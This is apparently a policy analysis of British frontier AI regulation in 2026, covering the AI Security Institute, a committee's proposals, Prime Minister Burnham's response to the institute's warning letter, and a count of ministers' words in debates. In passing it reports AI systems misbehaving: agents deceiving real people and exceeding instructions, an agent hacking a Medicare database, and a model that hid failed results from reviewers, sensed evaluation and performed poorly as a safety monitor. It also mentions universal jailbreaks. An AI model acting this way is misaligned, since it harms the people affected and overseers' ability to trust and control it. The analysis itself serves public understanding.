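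Another reason was that the institute's own agents had acted against real people that summer. Any rule on how to contain dangerous models during testing ought therefore to apply to the institute, which could not credibly inspect itself.

Keeping the institute separate from the regulator would help companies stay frank with testers only if the law limited what the institute passes on. Companies would soon treat the testers as regulators if everything they learned went to the regulator. But a regulator that received nothing would have to repeat the tests with its own staff, and would compete with the institute for the same few specialists. Parliament could require the institute to report only results above a set level of danger, but someone would have to set that level, which is the same problem as the first gap.

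### Developers abroad

The committee itself states the main difficulty, which is that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The MPs describe these firms as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

This is too pessimistic as a statement of law. Britain can set conditions on what foreign companies offer to people on its territory, as it already does in the Online Safety Act, which covers overseas services with links to the UK. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London. But a law that applies to a company may not change its behaviour, and a finding that the company's model is dangerous is not evidence that the law would do so.

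How much a British law could achieve depends on where the danger comes from. If a developer runs a model on its own computers and British customers pay to use it, Parliament could make access for testers, or a duty to report incidents, a condition of offering the model in Britain. The company could leave the British market instead, but it would probably comply, because these duties would cost it less than losing its British customers. A long delay before release would cost it more, and it might launch in Britain later than elsewhere.

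A ban on the model's sale in Britain would not hinder an attacker in another country who used it against a British hospital. The institute's cyber results are its most dramatic, but they are an awkward basis for the case for a law because they concern a danger that a domestic power to stop a model does little about. The findings on jailbreaks, which include dangers from people inside Britain, fit such a power better, as does the evidence about agents that exceed their instructions while working for an ordinary customer.

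Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish such models, and that cheap foreign systems could become "widely embedded in the economy". British law could place duties on businesses that build products from them, but it has little power over a developer that sells nothing in the UK or over someone who has already downloaded the files.

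The September dispute shows another limit. If a British access law had been in force, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced contradictory demands from the British and American governments, and the American government has more ways to hurt them. Ministers could have kept the models off the British market until the testers had seen them. That would have done some harm to British businesses and given ministers leverage, but it would not have guaranteed a test before the American release. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK" and reported that ministers were preparing to call for international regulation as well as tougher security.

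Some people see a domestic law as a way to get international rules. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that regulating the models, as well as their uses, would give Britain more influence abroad. Ritchie also thinks it could reduce the total burden of regulation, because one regulator could deal with a model's design instead of many sector regulators each considering it separately. Ritchie proposes enforcing the commitments companies have already made to manage risks and test before release.

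Australia is trying something similar. It announced an AI safety regulator in November, after an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare database, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). A rapid review there made 18 recommendations, including duties to report misaligned behaviour by AI systems and possible criminal-law changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct (EconoTimes, *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident*, 2026). The Australian government evidently thinks it can regulate developers headquartered in the United States, but nobody will know whether it is right until the regulator makes a demand and a company responds.

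The most effective duties would come from the developers' own governments. In June, members of Congress from both parties published a draft bill that would make large frontier developers plan for risks before releasing a model and report critical safety incidents to a federal centre, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). If Congress passed a similar law, a British reporting duty would add very little work for the companies, because they could send the British government much the same report, but the duty would also matter less.

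The committee thinks five approaches may all be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It does not claim that a British law would be enough, and alongside the report it called for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention during its G20 presidency in 2027. The jurisdiction objection is therefore a good reason to doubt some of the ten remedies, above all controls on training and internal use that would have to operate in California, but not to reject access and incident reporting, which Britain could make conditions of selling a product.

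### First responses

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the closest thing to a government response on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him at a hearing. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne replied that the principles echoed many in the committee's report.

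Burnham's proposals overlap with the committee's, especially on verification and reporting. But he offered them as the start of "a conversation about global guardrails", and did not promise a British law, a regulator or a legal right of access when he set them out. A few days later the business secretary rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, which came close to refusing the committee's third and fifth points.

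The developers' position is less clear. After the October hearing, Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be. Burnham said he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the four principles, Burnham referred to those conversations but named no company that had agreed to a binding duty. Ritchie, one of those arguing for a law from outside Parliament, wants the companies' existing promises enforced, which is a narrower demand than the committee's ten points.

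The government had not published its formal reply by early December. By convention it has until about 18 January 2027.

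## The institute's letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026

On 30 November, before setting out his four principles, Andy Burnham read MPs part of a letter that the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written to him the day before. The directors were worried about companies using AI to build more AI. Ministers had usually cited the number of models the institute had tested, and occasionally a test result. Burnham cited the directors' opinion about the future, which is harder to check.

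### AI that builds AI

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at length and gives two figures from developers. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

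OpenAI's figure measures how heavily the company uses AI, which could rise without research speeding up. Anthropic's is closer to what worried the directors, although it depends on what the company counts as leading a piece of work. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, doubling at least once every six weeks on average. That pace cannot last, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%, and the work people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

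The directors reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for a more extreme scenario in which AI builds more capable AI "without any human involvement". Each model would design a better successor, which would then do the same.

How fast that would happen depends on how much each generation speeds up the next. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first new model takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, and the total never reaches 24 months, however many generations follow. If each generation takes 90% as long as the last, the total approaches 120 months, or ten years. And if no model can take less than four months, because chips are scarce and training runs are long, progress stops accelerating once it reaches three generations a year.

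The directors did not claim to know which of these is closest to the truth. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could ever do the whole job alone.

### The limits of present safety techniques

The directors were also concerned about control, writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to the Reuters story *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

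The directors warned that AI systems could take over more and more of AI development, and speed it up, just as people became less able to monitor the systems. Each problem makes the other worse. As AI does more of the development, people see less of how the next model was made and have less time to check it.

In its November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, the institute said it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing significant harm.

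### Test results or judgement?

The developers' own figures support the letter's claim that AI is already helping to build AI. The institute's past work supports the claim that safety techniques have limits, since its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried and their own agents had deceived real people in the summer. But the conclusion about more capable systems is a judgement, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The lack of reliable evidence that safety techniques will work does not show that they will fail.

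The institute had been wary of such judgements before. It told readers of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* not to treat it as a forecast, and in May it said its curve for cyber tasks was not a prediction. In the letter, however, the directors told the Prime Minister what they believed might happen. That is a proper job for advisers, because he has to make decisions before all the evidence is available. But MPs can't check a belief as they would check a success rate, so how much weight they give it depends largely on how much they trust the directors.

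Newer test results are relevant to the point about monitoring. Faisal reports that the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra partly as a reviewer of transcripts, the records of what a model did. Developers increasingly need AI for this job because there are too many transcripts for people to read. GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. When it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, it missed them in 51%. This increase is surprising. The reasoning may have made bad behaviour look justified, but that is a guess.

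The model also hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected that someone was examining it. A model may behave better when it suspects a test than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is less reassuring.

This is stronger evidence than an opinion, but it covers only one model. The directors warned that monitoring could weaken over time, and showing that would require running the same test on older and newer models.

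### What Burnham told MPs

Burnham was giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He quoted the institute more carefully than most ministers had. According to the committee's transcript, he read out two passages of the letter and kept the words "highly uncertain" in both.

Between the two passages, the Prime Minister added his own comment that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". He did not present this as a quotation, but The Straits Times attributed it to the institute's letter and so presented his comment to readers abroad as a scientific body's finding. The remark is plausible if Anthropic's figure is a good guide, but it is hard to assess because the directors were unsure whether AI could reach that point at all.

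In his question, Liam Byrne had already said that some companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", though the directors had described this as an open question.

In its press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office left out the caveats. It dropped "highly uncertain" and wrote that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected", without saying who had expected what. It kept some caution, writing that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves few people or none. But it based this on Burnham's conversations with both the institute and "the leaders of AI labs", so readers could not tell which of them had said it.

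Self's *Burnham* (2026) used Burnham's phrase from the release, "a dangerous tipping point", in its headline. Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) added "soon", although neither passage that Burnham read out gives a date. PoliticsHome's headline, *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026), was closest to the directors' conclusion.

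### What came from the developers

The call for governments to act came at least partly from the companies. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. According to Byrne's copy of the transcript, Burnham told the committee that the people in the labs who wanted intervention were "becoming worried" that things were accelerating. Neither passage Burnham read from the letter recommends intervention.

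Developers' leaders know more about their own research than any outside tester, so their worry is worth hearing. They also have a commercial interest in what form intervention takes, since a company that wants to slow down benefits if its rivals have to slow down too. Burnham did not say what each of them had asked for.

Burnham also cited a statistic from another source, saying that more AI-assisted cyber attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. An attack that month had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take services offline three days before the hearing, and Burnham said its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools.

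These attacks made the hearing more urgent, but they are not evidence for the directors' conclusion. Using AI to break into a ministry is a different problem from AI systems that nobody can control. The number of attacks counted also depends on what victims notice and report, and organisations may have started looking harder for signs of AI.

### A letter written for the occasion?

The letter arrived on a Sunday. By Monday afternoon Burnham had four principles, a new Cabinet committee and a press release, and officials had probably prepared most of this before they saw the final text. Burnham told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and his office said he had asked the institute to publish the letter. The letter appeared on the government's website at about 3.25 pm, after he had begun reading from it, so the first MPs to respond had heard only his extracts.

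Nothing suggests that Burnham's office influenced the wording, and a press officer would have been unlikely to add the phrase "highly uncertain", which appears twice. But the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and ministers never gave it the independent status they promised in January 2025. Outsiders therefore have to trust that its directors would have written the same letter if the Prime Minister had planned to say that all was well.

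### What he announced

Burnham and his office announced five main measures:

- a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants the members of the G20 group of large economies to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027;
- a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair;
- details of new international standards, which the institute will publish before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December;
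- £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review;
- an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and to developers who want an independent evaluation of their models.

Burnham based the compact on his four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The directors had just told him that nobody knows how to make a model behave consistently as intended, which makes this the hardest guardrail to achieve. Governments can agree to the aim, but that won't show developers how to meet it. A stricter agreement would say what a developer must do if it cannot meet the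 aim, such as stop training or delay a release, but none of the four guardrails mentions stopping.

The second would require developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third would let independent experts check how developers manage those risks. Governments could require both without any scientific advance. His office left out his useful suggestion that the experts might work inside the companies. If AI takes over much of the work of building AI, the riskiest stage may come before there is a finished model to test, and someone inside the company would be more likely to see that stage.

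The fourth is that AI should be a force for good, built for science and medicine and "kept out of the hands of bad actors". That would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, many of which come from China, a G20 member.

Much of the programme predated the letter. In September Burnham had told the United Nations that Britain would be an "honest broker" and use its G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. AISI had begun the work on standards, though more tentatively, in its paper of 12 October. Seven weeks later ministers promised details of international standards within about a fortnight.

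The money was already in the Budget, and the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of it would go to testing, so the letter's effect is easiest to see in the prominence Burnham gave the subject. The letter may also have led to some of the rest, but Burnham credited the labs and other leaders as well as the institute.

The bill amendment had more to do with the attack on the DWP. It would only commit the government to reviewing whether the new cyber rules should cover its own services. As the Prime Minister's Office described it, the amendment would place no duty on companies that build AI models.

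### No promise of a law

Burnham did not promise a frontier AI law at the hearing. When an MP asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that countries should first agree on common principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He said the cyber bill contains ways to add further requirements, but acknowledged that it does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI.

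Burnham followed up the same evening in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). Two days later, Business Quarter reported that the government still had no timetable for an AI law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had wanted comprehensive AI legislation, but ministers' reply, ten days before the hearing, stressed the role of existing regulators.

Burnham used the institute's letter to justify seeking a particular agreement. He did not use it to justify a law at home, although the business committee had called for one less than two weeks earlier. Ministers in the Lords had cited the institute's testing as a substitute for a law, but Burnham instead gave a new reason for waiting, which was that Britain should legislate after other countries had agreed what to legislate for.

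One argument for that order is that the main developers sell their models in many countries, so common rules would be easier to follow and harder to evade than different rules in each.

But a government can negotiate and legislate at the same time, and a law already in force would give British negotiators a working example. The timetable is also slow given the warning. Burnham wants the compact agreed at a summit in November 2027, a year after he told MPs that AI development was accelerating. At Anthropic, the share of research led by AI rose from almost none to a quarter in six months. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit, but did not say what Britain would do first.

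His third guardrail would probably need a British law anyway, because an agreement among governments does not by itself give independent experts the right to enter a company or see its records. Without a law, they would still need the company's consent, as the institute does now.

### Reactions

The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called the developments "very significant" and the four principles "very clear".

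Another MP at the hearing, Alex Sobel, had been asking for a much stronger measure, a ban on superintelligence. In September more than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to back his proposal, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). One way superintelligence might arise is through AI that improves itself without people, so the letter gives Sobel's supporters a better argument than they had in September, although it does not settle whether a ban would work.

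Burnham's "core principle", that humans must always keep control of AI, was not new either. Finland had led an international declaration that said much the same, and Britain had not signed it by late September (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). The declaration also called for mandatory measures before a model is released, which may be why ministers held back.

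In industry, Amodei has outlined a plan for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, The Straits Times reported. This limit would go beyond Burnham's four guardrails, which concern how well people can see and control development rather than how fast it goes. The directors warned about both speed and control because they feared that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to control them.

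The compact's prospects depend heavily on Washington and Beijing. Hours before Burnham's speech to the United Nations in September, Donald Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". At the Liaison Committee, Burnham described his proposals as guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase", so that everyone would be "talking the same language". Politico found American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements inside the government, according to Enikos' Greek summary of its reporting, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). The summary's headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests an agreement among countries that choose to join rather than the whole G20.

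On 2 December Narayan suggested that members of the public open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). In Barker's account, Narayan was responding to the threat of more attacks like the one on the DWP, rather than to the test results the institute had published the day before.

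## Ministers' words counted, and the dispute over what they show

Burnham told MPs what the institute thought when he read from the directors' letter in November. Ministers had seldom done that in the debates of the previous winter, spring and summer. They usually told members that the institute existed and was testing models, and they praised it. A count of their words shows how consistently they did this.

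### Thirty-five mentions in eight debates

The count covers everything ministers said in eight debates between December 2025 and July 2026. The transcripts are on two websites that reprint the official record. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) and *AI Systems* (2026) contain the ministers' words from the first two debates, and Westminster Brief (2026) contains the exchange of 3 February. The table names the site for the other debates.

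Each sentence in which a minister named the institute counts as one mention. If the minister carried on about it in the next sentence without naming it, that sentence belongs to the same mention. The classes are:

- Specific result: the minister says what a test found. Nothing in the eight debates qualified. Narayan's written statement of September 2026 would have, because he told Parliament how fast the length of cyber tasks was doubling.
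- Tests: the minister says that the institute tests models or sees them early, how many it has tested, or that companies use its findings, but not what it found. On 8 January Lord Leong said it "has now tested more than 30 frontier models".
- Reputation: the minister praises the institute or its standing. On 29 January Baroness Lloyd called it "world leading, with global impact".
- Policy conclusion: the minister bases a government decision on what the testing revealed. On 16 June the minister said the government had advised companies "in light of the risks" that Mythos and Fable might pose.

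A mention that fits two classes goes into the more informative one, so praise counts as reputation only when the minister said nothing about testing. Eleven mentions fit none of the four classes and have their own column. They concern subjects such as the institute's funding, research grants and advice to officials.

| Debate | Transcript | Specific result | Tests | Reputation | Policy conclusion | Other | Total |
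|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025, Commons (Westminster Hall) | Parallel Parliament | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 January 2026, Lords | Parallel Parliament | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 29 January 2026, Lords | Parallel Parliament | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 February 2026, Lords | Westminster Brief | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 May 2026, Commons | Westminster Brief | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
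| 4 June 2026, Lords | Parallel Parliament | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 June 2026, Lords | Westminster Brief | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 16 July 2026, Lords | Westminster Brief | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 0 | 15 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 35 |

Ministers used the figure of 30 in five of the eight debates and called the institute world-leading in five. They never described what a model had done in a test.

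Counting one mention as a policy conclusion is generous, because the minister named only "risks", not a finding, and the decision was to advise the companies that might be attacked. On 4 June Lloyd also mentioned guidance to businesses straight after the published findings on Mythos. That mention is counted under tests because she did not say the findings led to the guidance, but a more generous reader would count it as a second policy conclusion.

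Ministers drew at least one policy conclusion from the institute's work, although the column is nearly empty. On 29 January, Lloyd said that voluntary testing was "the best way to proceed", but she based this on the number of tests.

### What so small a sample cannot show

Eight debates are too few to establish how ministers usually speak. Even if they were a random sample, finding no test result in any of them would be compatible with ministers citing one in up to about 31% of such debates. (At that rate, the chance of eight debates without one is 0.69⁸, or about 5%.) The sample is also not random, because all eight debates were about AI safety, AI regulation or national security. Lloyd's speech on 29 January accounts for nearly a quarter of the mentions.

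The count also requires a minister's complete words, so it leaves out exchanges known only from extracts, such as the one on 26 January in which Lloyd spoke of "a sharp rise in AI capabilities". Including that exchange would probably add one to the column that is now empty.

Some of the sorting is a matter of judgment. A second reader would probably move a few mentions between "reputation" and "other", but would have difficulty finding a test result among them. One of the 16 July mentions counts only if "UKAC" in the transcript is a mishearing of the institute's initials.

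A count of speeches in Parliament also cannot show what ministers say elsewhere, or what influences them. Kyle in Munich, and Kendall and Jarvis in their letter to businesses, cited results that ministers left out of these debates. A minister with half a minute to reply may also find it easier to give a round number than to explain a success rate on simulated networks. But members had mostly asked about a law, and ministers answered many of them by describing the testing. There is a wider dispute over whether that is a good answer.

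### Does voluntary testing work?

In October Taylor asked in *The House*, a magazine about Parliament, whether the institute was "still fit for purpose" as calls for regulation grew, but also credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China. People in the dispute disagree about whether voluntary testing can take the place of a law, though few of them think the institute is bad at testing models.

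Ministers say that it works, and they have support from outside government. On 4 June Lord Harper cited Matt Clifford, who later took a lobbying job at Anthropic, for the view that the institute is world-leading and lets Britain test models robustly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who are critical of the present arrangements, still call the institute "highly effective". Besides the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found before models were released, they point out that:

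- several other national safety institutes use Inspect, its free software for testing models;
- it has attracted leading technical staff although private companies pay more;
- ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

These are real achievements, but only the vulnerabilities are evidence for voluntary access. The institute could write good software and recruit good people just as well under a law that gave it a right to test. Even the vulnerabilities don't show that voluntary access works better than such a law, because nobody knows what the institute would have found with a legal right to test.

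The Ada Lovelace Institute argued the opposite in July. It found that the AI Security Institute had built "world-class technical capacity" but still relied on companies' cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identified a harm.

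The September dispute, which began ten weeks later, is the critics' best evidence on access. Defenders can fairly reply that diplomacy restored the testing in 17 days and that a British law would not have bound the White House. That reply does not address the critics' other complaint, that the developer alone decides what to do when testers find something serious. A peer said on 16 June that this had happened with Anthropic's newest models, and the minister did not contradict him.

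### What a law might cost

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's most direct argument against compulsory testing. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law, as Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He also said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass", according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Business Quarter reports his reasons: American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so a British law could do little to slow them, and it might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself.

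The first reason is a sound reply to people who want to slow AI down. But a duty to let independent testers see a model has a different aim, and it could succeed without slowing AI down.

The second reason is more serious. If a developer skips the British market rather than submit a model for testing, British companies lose a product and the testers still do not see it. In the debate of 4 June, Lord Black, a Conservative peer, offered some evidence from another area of law on how likely this is. Britain's competition regulator had imposed binding requirements on Google's search business. The day before the debate, Google had announced that it would give publishers in Britain and elsewhere more control over the use of their work. Black concluded that large technology companies "will not flee" from proportionate regulation.

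Black is deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, so he has an interest in rules that help publishers. One example also cannot settle the matter, because Google already had a large British search business to protect, and a developer with few British customers might decide differently. But Reynolds was speculating too. The clearest case in 2026 of Britain losing access to frontier models was in June, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them, and British rules played no part in that.

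Reynolds spoke the day after Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before selling them. She wanted this to become an established requirement, like the safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and she included open-weight models. Business Quarter does not report her asking for an Act of Parliament, but the law requires those checks on aircraft and medicines, so her comparison is hard to square with the business secretary's position. She also compared the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with the institute's £80 million, a ratio of at least 25,000 to one. That sets a whole industry against one British body, but it suggests how little testing the institute could do even with full legal powers.

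A law might also damage the goodwill that Clifford had asked ministers to preserve. That risk is greater if the testers also become the enforcers, which is why the Commons business committee wanted to keep the two roles separate.

Another worry is that a law would soon be out of date. Harper gave the example of the Online Safety Act and said he did not want Parliament to be "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time". Leong said on 8 January that a single bill might "miss something". How serious this problem is depends on what the law contains. A right to test any model above a certain size, with the threshold left to regulations, would stay useful much longer than a list of dangerous capabilities with a pass mark for each, which would date quickly.

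On 4 June Lord Tarassenko suggested a remedy of this kind, using "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers alter an Act of Parliament by regulation. These powers are quick because Parliament examines regulations much less closely than bills. In the same debate Lord Clement-Jones, who also wants an AI law, objected to such powers in the government's growth bill as a "power grab". Supporters of an AI law therefore disagree about how much scrutiny to give up for speed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says only that regulation must become "more flexible".

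### Existing regulators

The government usually argues that Britain already regulates AI. When an MP asked in February 2026 how adequate that regulation was, Narayan replied that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use and that the institute's work "complemented" this. In the same month, according to the UK Parliament transcript, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing liability laws apply to AI just as they do to linear regression, a much older and simpler statistical method.

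This is right in principle, and some of the regulators have considerable powers. Leong reminded peers in January that Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its revenue, whichever is greater. But a law that covers AI may still do little in practice. Narayan told MPs in December that equality law prevents discrimination by AI systems. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British case on the kind of algorithmic bias she had raised. Narayan offered to look at any gap Russell could identify.

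Lord Holmes raised another difficulty on 4 June when he asked Lloyd what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. She replied that consistency is not always the first priority, and that each regulator knows its own market best. That may be true where a regulator exists, but it doesn't answer his question about fields without one. The Bishop of Hereford argued in the same debate that the gravest risks are not specific to any sector. If he is right, no sector regulator is responsible for them.

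This is probably the government's weakest argument against a frontier AI law in particular, because that bill was meant to cover what developers do before anyone else can use their models.

### Understanding before law

Sunak argued in 2023 that a state cannot write sensible laws for something it does not understand, and that argument has outlasted his government. Baroness Alexander told peers on 4 June that he had, the week before, again advised against Britain moving first. Leong gave the Lords a more balanced version in January, saying that without a shared scientific understanding, governments risk "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation".

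Most critics would accept that, but they reply that nobody has said how much understanding is enough, and that a legal right to test models would add to it. Baroness Harding partly agrees with the government. On 4 June she opposed hurried legislation and repeated her call for a commission. But on her account, delay also makes a crude law more likely. With social media, she said, governments did nothing until the harm was done, and people then called for bans.

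Lord Rees, the astronomer, raised a problem that more research may not solve. He said international control of nuclear weapons is feasible because building a bomb takes large, conspicuous facilities, which cyber criminals and makers of dangerous viruses don't need. Frontier AI partly resembles both cases. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, so a government can find the developers, but it cannot find everyone who later downloads an open-weight model.

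### Reassurance and candour

Critics also say that testing without powers makes people feel safer than they are. Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, compares frontier AI to an aircraft whose own engineers think it has a one-in-five chance of crashing. Nobody would be content to regulate only how airlines used it. Ritchie also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that if it matters so much when one company changes its self-regulation, that is "a giant flashing sign that it should be a regulated thing". The remark carries some weight because regulation would bind Clark's own company, though an established developer may also find regulation easier to bear than its smaller rivals would.

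A weakness of the comparison with aircraft is that engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from long experience of similar aircraft, while estimates of the danger from advanced AI are mostly opinion. A defender of the present policy could say that this is why Britain needs an institute to do research first. Ritchie answers that even a 1% chance would be far too high.

There is not much evidence that testing has reassured the public. In December Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 72% said they would be more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. In June Clement-Jones cited Ada Lovelace Institute polling in which 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with powers of enforcement. Neither poll, as quoted, asked about the AI Security Institute. But if its work had persuaded most people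 that Britain could manage without a regulator, support for one should be well below 89%.

The charge is more accurate as a description of what happens in Parliament. Ministers repeatedly answered requests for a law by describing the testing. Leong mistakenly gave an assurance on 22 January that the institute did all the necessary safety tests, and a member who believed this would have had less reason to press for a law.

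A related worry is that testers who need companies' permission will hesitate to publish anything harsh. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute's way of working "revolves around maintaining access", but they do not accuse it of holding back criticism. The suspicion has some grounds. The institute left models and developers unnamed in its reports of May 2024 and December 2025, and in June a minister praised its "great relationships" with the developers it tests.

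The institute's more recent publications are evidence against the charge. It attributed most of the unauthorised actions to a named Anthropic model in its August incident report, and wrote in the *Trends Report* that it had found jailbreaks for every system. A body anxious to please developers would be unlikely to write either. Outsiders cannot judge the unpublished work, where any softening would be. A legal right of access would remove one reason for the institute to be tactful, but it would still depend on ministers for its money.

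### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

While ministers were declining to set a date for a frontier AI bill, Parliament passed narrower rules on AI in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The Act:

- creates an offence covering AI models built to generate images of child sexual abuse, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which the published text marks as not yet in force;
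- makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply "nudification tools", according to the government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*;
- requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of being told, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026);
- lets ministers make regulations about illegal AI-generated content by amending the Online Safety Act, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's briefing.

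A person who tests whether a model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) therefore proposed a provision giving authorised testers a legal defence, which also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Later that month, Hanson described it to the Lords as a defence for people authorised "to test and investigate technologies" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

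MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) described this as a new obligation on developers, with "approved testers" who would have the power to inspect models. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a weaker measure, a power for ministers to permit suitable organisations to hold such models for testing. This permission protects testers from prosecution but does not oblige developers to hand anything over.

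In March Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, tried to go further by proposing an offence of supplying a chatbot that nobody had assessed for the risk of promoting terrorism or threatening national security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Her proposal covered subjects close to the institute's own and would have made an assessment compulsory. Ministers tabled their own amendment. In April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on hers and complained that ministers had agreed to meet her only after tabling theirs, as Parallel Parliament records. In May Narayan described the result to MPs as a power to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Clyde & Co writes that the Act also created an offence of supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited material, but Narayan did not mention an offence.

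In the eight debates, no minister used the institute's findings to justify any of this. On 10 December Narayan mentioned the new offence on abuse-image models and, in the next sentence, the institute's 30 models, but he didn't connect them. In May he listed the chatbot power and the institute as separate things the government was doing. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, the evidence peers heard about AI-generated abuse images came from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material. The foundation was also the government's example of an approved tester.

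The institute may have contributed in private, since Kyle had announced in February 2025 that its criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on this crime. But on the public record, the closest its findings have come to supporting a narrower law is Narayan's promise in September 2026 to use its evidence when deciding whether to strengthen a statutory code of practice on cyber security.

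The Act also weakens the claim that AI is best regulated at the point of use. The offences on image generators and nudification tools apply to people who make or supply the software, before anyone has used it on a victim. Ministers could fairly answer that such tools have no legitimate purpose, so Parliament can ban them without deciding how much risk to accept. Parliament would have to make that decision in a law on frontier models, which have thousands of legitimate uses.
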